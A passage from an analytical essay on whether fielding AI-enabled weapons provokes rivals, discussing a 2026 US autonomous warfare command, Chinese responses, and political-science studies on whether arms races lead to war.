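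The war in Ukraine has probably done more than the parade to make states want AI drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition between great powers, because they show which weapons work. Adoption probably provokes rivals more when a weapon has proved effective, since they have little reason to copy one that failed.

Blanchard (2014), a former general counsel of the US Air Force, argued from a similar premise in *Autonomous Weapons* that there would be no arms race. He thought a weapon that couldn't tell civilians from soldiers would be even worse at choosing the most important targets, and that an enemy could easily fool it with decoys. He added that no major power was rushing to build one. He was wrong about the race, partly because software proved useful even when a person still chose the target. But he was right that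 states mostly want weapons that work. A government that fields a bad AI weapon early wastes money without provoking much of a response, but one that fields a good weapon and shows it off should expect rivals to copy it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 is a clearer test of whether the United States is reacting to rivals, because he gave his reasons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), he said that the Pentagon's system for buying weapons couldn't keep up with change on the battlefield, and that Ukraine showed the need for systems that armies can adapt quickly. The Pentagon had put its uncrewed systems under a single office three months earlier. None of the reasons he gave depends on a Chinese drone, although a speech to American troops may leave out what worries planners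 most.

For the next year, a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt will have soldiers, engineers and companies test autonomous systems together in exercises and, where possible, in combat. The command itself needs congressional approval, according to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet that cites Reuters. Xinhua reports that Luckey, whose company sells autonomous weapons, will help lead a separate Pentagon study of the future of warfare with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, the former speaker of the House. A foreign planner might reasonably discount a threat assessment written by that group, but would still have to prepare for the weapons the group recommends.

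Neither China nor Russia seems to have responded officially to the announcement, which Xinhua and Interfax both reported without any comment from their governments. China had already stated its general position in March 2026, when, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance". A state might say this because it felt threatened or because it wanted to slow a competitor down while it caught up.

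The lack of an official response is weak evidence that the command provoked nobody. Governments rarely announce that a rival's speech has changed their plans, and a real response would be contracts and units that appear years later. Rivals are also more likely to notice the money than the speech. In May, China Review News, a Hong Kong outlet, reported that the budget of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise about 240-fold, from $226 million to $54.6 billion. Xi and Trump agreed on human control of military AI seven weeks after the speech. No public evidence connects that agreement to the command, though someone who believes in bargaining from strength could credit the command for it.

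Under the deployment condition, the command gives China no reason to field anything new, because so far it is only an announcement and a budget request. But anyone in Beijing who expects China to be weaker once the command is fully working in October 2027 has a reason to hurry, which is the danger Fearon described.

### Do arms races lead to wars?

If arms races usually led to war, a government would have a strong reason not to start one. Defense One's 2015 article *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* states that arms races make war "more likely and more violent", but offers no data. Political scientists have been collecting data since the 1970s and still disagree about whether arms races lead to war.

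In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Arms races came before 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those 28 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases, and the evidence for the spiral is weaker than it looks.

In 1983 Paul Diehl counted the disputes differently and used another measure of military build-ups. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides ended in war, and that about three-quarters of the wars happened without such a build-up. Susan Sample re-examined the evidence in 1997 and found that build-ups did make war more likely, though her later work suggested that this link disappeared once major powers had nuclear weapons.

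All three studied only disputes that had already started, so a race that deterred a dispute would not appear in their data. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by studying long-standing rivals whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, which counts against the deterrence account.

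A dangerous rivalry can lead to both an arms race and a war, so none of this shows that the races caused the wars. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs of states are dangerous and 80 are calm. Of the dangerous pairs, 80% race and 30% go to war, while of the calm pairs, 10% race and 1% go to war. Even if racing has no effect on the chance of war within either group, about 20% of the racing pairs will go to war, about eight times the 2.5% rate among the others.

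The statistics could even hide successful deterrence. If racing halves the chance of war for every pair that races, from an average of about 20% to about 10%, those pairs will still fight at four times the rate of the others. A researcher who compared only the two rates would conclude that races are dangerous, even though they prevented half the wars that the racing pairs would otherwise have fought.

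Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races were associated with war only between established rivals, and mainly in the later stages of the rivalry. Some of the problem remains, since some rivals are more dangerous than others and a government often arms because it knows something about its neighbour's plans that no data set records.

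*Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) presents a model in which an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and the lack of one can sometimes lead to violence. Arlt describes a disagreement about races to build better weapons, the kind of race AI would cause. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator thought these more dangerous than races to build more weapons, because a state needs a larger arsenal to deter a technologically advanced opponent. Samuel Huntington had argued in 1958 that races to build more weapons were more dangerous.

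Most of the statistical studies also measure total military spending or forces, and AI drones can be a small part of either. A government that fields a few thousand cheap drones may not be in an arms race by any of these definitions. To estimate E for its own neighbour, it would learn more from how that neighbour reacted to the last few weapons the government bought, especially whether the neighbour changed its plans.
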